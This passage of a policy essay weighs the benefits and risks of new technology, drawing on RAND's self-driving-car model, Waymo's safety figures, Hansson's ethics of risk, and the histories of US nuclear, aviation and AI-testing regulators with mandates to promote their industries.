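| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

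Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. According to *The Enemy of Good*, their main report, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Very little of this gain comes from the years when the cars are only slightly better than people. Assuming a constant 40,000 deaths a year and steady growth in use and safety, the formula gives about 840,000 lives saved for early introduction and 430,000 for waiting, a ratio close to RAND's. Only about 7% of the 840,000 are saved before 2035. Nearly all the rest depend on having many excellent cars on the road by 2040, when the waiting policy is only starting.

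The result therefore depends on how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. Users enter both rates into the model, which doesn't predict them. Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road would also slow their improvement.

A bad early crash could also turn the public against the technology. In the same rough calculation, a backlash that delayed the cars until 2050 would reduce the lives saved by 2070 to about 190,000. Early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash exceeded about 60%. Kalra thinks the best policy is probably somewhere between early and later introduction.

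### What the crash data add

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has enough driverless mileage to test part of this. Waymo compares its cars' first 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
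| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on how it calculates the human benchmark. For example, it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

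Further evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

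The data provide less evidence about deaths, which RAND's model counts, because at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo's record partly supports RAND's argument. Cars this safe would save many lives if more people used them, so delaying them now would lead to many avoidable deaths. But *The Enemy of Good* called it implausible that cars would improve rapidly without widespread use, and Waymo's became much safer than human drivers while the fleet was still small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over just 7.1 million miles. The improvement did take years, since the project began in 2009, and it covered a few cities rather than every road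 a private owner might use. Still, a limited rollout was a workable alternative to selling mediocre cars to everyone or keeping them all off the road.

The benefit of one company's self-driving cars can't justify another company's cars either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

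A regulator that wanted to admit any car at least 10% safer than a human driver would also struggle to identify one. At the human injury rate in the table, it would take about 90 million miles of driving to clearly distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. For deaths, it would take nearly 30 billion miles. A much larger improvement would be detectable in far fewer miles, so a demanding threshold is more practical to check.

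### When one group gains and another loses

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that self-driving cars might reduce total deaths while killing more cyclists, and that society might reasonably refuse that trade-off.

Hansson, the risk philosopher whom Porter and colleagues quote, distinguishes two ways of weighing in *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004). If $b_i$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $r_i$ the risk to that person, collective weighing requires only that

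$$\sum_i (b_i-r_i)>0,$$

while individual weighing requires $b_i-r_i>0$ for every person. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 20 deaths a year among people in cars and cause three more among cyclists. They pass the collective test, with 17 fewer deaths, but fail the individual one, because people who only cycle are worse off. Doctors normally use individual weighing and would not give a patient a harmful drug because it helped somebody else.

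Taken literally, though, individual weighing would let almost anyone veto almost anything. An ambulance speeding to an emergency endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from that trip. Hansson answers that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians can accept the ambulance because they may need one themselves. This reasoning would not justify the three extra deaths unless cyclists gained in some other way, and the city would first have to see whether it could protect them, for example with separate lanes.

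Waymo's figures suggest that this fear has not come true for its cars. Compared with human drivers, they had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But these are averages over large groups and can hide a new danger to a smaller one. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating nearly 2,900 robotaxis after further complaints that they illegally passed stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) adds that the regulators question whether a 2025 software recall worked. A good overall record doesn't excuse a fault that endangers children and the company may be able to fix.

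Hansson's argument therefore supports counting benefits separately for each group. Leaving benefits out altogether would make it harder to see which groups face risks that outweigh their benefits.

### Good deeds and human rights

Human-rights standards put a stricter limit on weighing benefits against harms. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies may act to promote human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". A company that gives a million children a free AI tutor still has to stop its hiring tool from discriminating.

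The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, takes a compatible approach. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* defines risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, and contrasts this with NIST's two-sided meaning. It covers harm from a company's own products, as well as harm the company contributes to or is directly linked to through suppliers and customers. Under the guidance, the company should rank these impacts by severity and likelihood, then stop, prevent or reduce them. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should also help repair the damage. These duties apply even if somebody else benefits.

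The rule works well for the tutor and the hiring tool because the two are unrelated, but it is harder to apply when the same decision causes both the benefit and the harm. Suppose the hospital group withdrew its stroke tool because of the one death it causes each year. Twenty other patients would then die, and they have an interest in life and health too. Counting them is part of assessing how the decision affects patients, not a way to excuse a harm with an unrelated good deed.

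The non-offset rule also leaves companies free to pursue benefits, but they can't use those benefits to justify violating someone's rights. A framework could therefore encourage useful AI and still forbid trading rights for benefits.

### Developers as judges of their own benefits

Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that developers have an interest in the answer when they weigh their own products' benefits. Even honest errors in their estimates won't cancel out among the products they release. Suppose ten products each do as much good as harm, and their developers honestly overestimate the benefits of five and underestimate those of the other five. If developers release only products that seem to do more good than harm, they will release the five whose benefits they overestimated.

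Developers estimate their own risks as well as their own benefits, and nobody concludes that risk management should ignore risk. Either kind of estimate should be judged by whether outsiders can check it. Waymo publishes a list that links its crash figures to reports it must file with the federal government, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Insurance claims are a further check, because an insurer that underestimates crashes loses money. A claim that a future model will speed up science is much harder to test.

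Independent researchers can have connections to an industry too. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had previously worked on Google's driverless cars. It said neither he nor the companies had influenced the research. Readers can at least change the assumptions in RAND's model and check whether the conclusion still holds, which they can't do with a developer's unexplained judgement that benefits outweigh risks.

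### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected benefit is the average benefit across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It is a reasonable guide when a decision-maker faces many small risks and can learn from mistakes, but it can be a very poor one when a single mistake would leave no chance to try again.

Suppose that each year a new technology has a 99% chance of making society 10% richer and a 1% chance of destroying it. The gamble raises expected wealth by 8.9%, so someone who maximised expected wealth would accept it every year. After 100 years, expected wealth would be about 5,000 times its starting level, but there would be a 63% chance that society no longer existed. The high average comes entirely from the 37% of cases in which society survived.

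A defender of expected benefit can reply that the calculation leaves out most of the harm destruction would do. If it included the lives and happiness of everyone who would otherwise have lived, the gamble would look terrible. That is right in principle, but the answer then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the true chance of disaster is one in a million a year, the gamble might be worth taking, but no one can learn the true chance by taking the gamble repeatedly.

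Caution can also be catastrophic. AI might help prevent a pandemic, for instance, and a society that delayed it too long could suffer one. Releasing the technology later wouldn't bring back the people it would have saved in the meantime. But delay usually leaves more options open, because a government can release next year a technology it holds back this year, but can't undo a release that has irreversible effects.

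RAND's argument for learning through use depends on being able to recover from failures. A faulty robotaxi can kill people, but regulators can take it off the road and engineers can study the crash. The argument doesn't carry over to a highly capable AI model that could help someone start a pandemic, and a limit that benefits can't override is easier to defend for such a model.

### Two regulators that had to promote their industries

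In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of encouraging a nuclear power industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics accused it of playing down doubts, including those of its own experts, about whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

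Separation didn't quickly change how the regulator worked. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited many of its staff and practices from its predecessor. After the accident, the regulator tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and no US power reactor has melted down since. The accident explains those reforms at least as well as the split five years earlier does.

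More recently, critics have made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety has too little reason to approve useful reactors. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. This moved the regulator towards considering benefits as well as limiting harm, but Congress did not make it responsible for producing those benefits or ask it to promote the industry again.

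A 1958 law gave a similar double mandate to the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner caused a crash in Florida that killed all 110 people on board. Investigators partly blamed the FAA because it had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. That October Congress removed promotion from the agency's stated mission.

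This was a much smaller change than the one in nuclear power. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. Another section of the law still directs the agency to encourage the development of civil aviation.

US airline travel became much safer over the next decade, but it had been getting safer for decades, and better warning systems and voluntary incident reporting also helped. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts. The FAA had no legal duty to promote the industry at the time, which shows that a regulator can get too close to an industry even without one.

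The histories of US nuclear and aviation regulation better support the modest claim that a double mandate gives people good reason to doubt a regulator's safety judgements, and that changing the wording of its mission does little unless its staff, incentives and dependence on the industry change too. They don't prove that separation saves lives, because neither industry had a second US regulator that kept both jobs to compare with.

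### CAISI and AI adoption

The same question now arises for the US government's AI testing centre. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that NIST's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

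By March 2026, promoting AI adoption was prominent among CAISI's aims. In a presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) listed supporting "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among CAISI's focus areas. The list also included shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI and supporting its secure deployment. CAISI was also testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. GovCIO Media (2026) describes a CAISI project to reduce barriers to using AI agents in healthcare, finance and education.

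NIST has since renamed the centre again. Its current aims, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focus on testing, security and standards, and no longer include promoting adoption within the US. The centre must still guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards. The adoption projects may still be running despite the new list of aims.

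CAISI lacks the regulatory power that the Atomic Energy Commission had, and can't license a model or forbid its release. Lutnick said of AI that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and companies submit to CAISI's tests voluntarily. A biased judgement from CAISI would therefore do less direct damage than one from a nuclear regulator.

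Honest testing can also support AI adoption, and the UK government makes the same argument about assurance. Stevie Bergman, who leads CAISI's work on applied systems, told a conference that organisations need to be able to evaluate AI systems to decide which to adopt.

The two aims conflict when the right advice is not to use a system. If CAISI's managers measure success by how many organisations adopt AI, a warning that stops a hospital from buying a dangerous tool will look like a failure. CAISI also compares American and Chinese models, and reported that the Chinese ones were much more vulnerable to attacks that hijack AI agents. That may well be true, but a body whose job is to support American AI would want to find it. CAISI's agreements with leading developers provide for sharing evaluation results confidentially, so outsiders often can't check whether its job of promoting American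 AI has influenced its work. None of this is evidence that CAISI has hidden or distorted a result, but publishing its methods and more of its results would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### One body for limits, another for benefits

One way to avoid the conflict is to have one body set limits on risk and another pursue benefits within them. In the hospital group, a safety officer could decide the conditions under which doctors may use the stroke tool and could suspend it. A different manager would be responsible for introducing it at the other nine hospitals. If that manager did badly, patients would miss out on a benefit, but the safety officer would have no reason to overlook a fault in the tool.

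The safety officer would still have to consider the tool's benefits when setting the limit, but wouldn't get credit for increasing them. For harms that could be catastrophic and irreversible, the limit could hold regardless of the expected benefits.

One drawback of this arrangement is that a body blamed only for accidents may set limits that are too strict, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One remedy is to make it publish an estimate of the benefits people lose because of each major restriction, and to let an outside reviewer challenge that estimate. Another is to set deadlines for its decisions, so that it can't block a useful system by failing to decide.

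Two bodies also provide little protection if both answer to someone who wants more adoption. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Inside an AI company, the safety team and the product team usually report to the same chief executive. The safety team won't be independent unless it controls its own budget and has the right to take disagreements to the board.

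The US may instead give the industry a larger role in setting limits. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that a White House plan involving six leading developers may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar organisation, but a government regulator supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Without such supervision, the companies that profit from releasing a model would also decide how much risk everyone else has to accept.
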